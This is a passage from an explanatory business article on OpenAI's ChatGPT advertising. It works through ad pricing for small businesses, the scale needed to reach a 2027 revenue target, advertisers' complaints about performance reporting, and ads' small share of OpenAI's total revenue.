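The prices Elliott predicts would help advertisers like the deli at OpenAI's expense. At $15 per thousand views, a click would cost about $1.50, and Maria's hypothetical shoe shop would break even if one visitor in 27 bought something, compared with one in ten at $4 a click. She would still lose money at the average purchase rate in the study of online shops, but a business with a higher profit per order might not.

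The analyst Eric Seufert's point that OpenAI's 2030 goal depends on small and medium-sized businesses also applies to 2027. If the whole $11 billion came from shops spending $25 every day, OpenAI would need 1.2 million of them, about 12 times the number of businesses that had ever run a campaign by October. Larger advertisers will provide much of the money, but they would have to raise their budgets substantially.

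Whether small firms keep buying ChatGPT ads depends partly on whether they can see results. Grace Harmon, an EMARKETER analyst who appeared on the podcast with Elliott, said in May that OpenAI gave advertisers very little information about how their ads performed and lacked the systems that Google and Meta had built over many years. OpenAI addressed part of that criticism a few days later, when it opened conversion tracking to businesses in the United States. But agencies were still complaining of weak performance days before the August announcement, MediaPost reported.

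### A small part of OpenAI's revenue

Ads remain a minor business for OpenAI. The company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At their pre-holiday pace of $2 billion, ads made up about 4% of that. The Cyber Monday figure would raise that share to 6%, but that calculation compares one unusually good day with a steadier measure of the whole company's revenue.

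OpenAI's total annualized revenue had been almost the same in September, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. That was already a disappointment, since earlier reports had put it about $20 billion higher (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Between the end of September and late November, the ad run rate probably rose by about $700 million. That is a large increase for the ad business but only about 1.5% of the company's total, so rounding the total to "about $50 billion" can hide it.

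OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for the full year, EconoTimes reported in its article on Friar's remarks. Ad revenue of $700 million to $800 million would be about 2% of that. The $11 billion target for 2027 is more than a fifth of the company's current annualized revenue.
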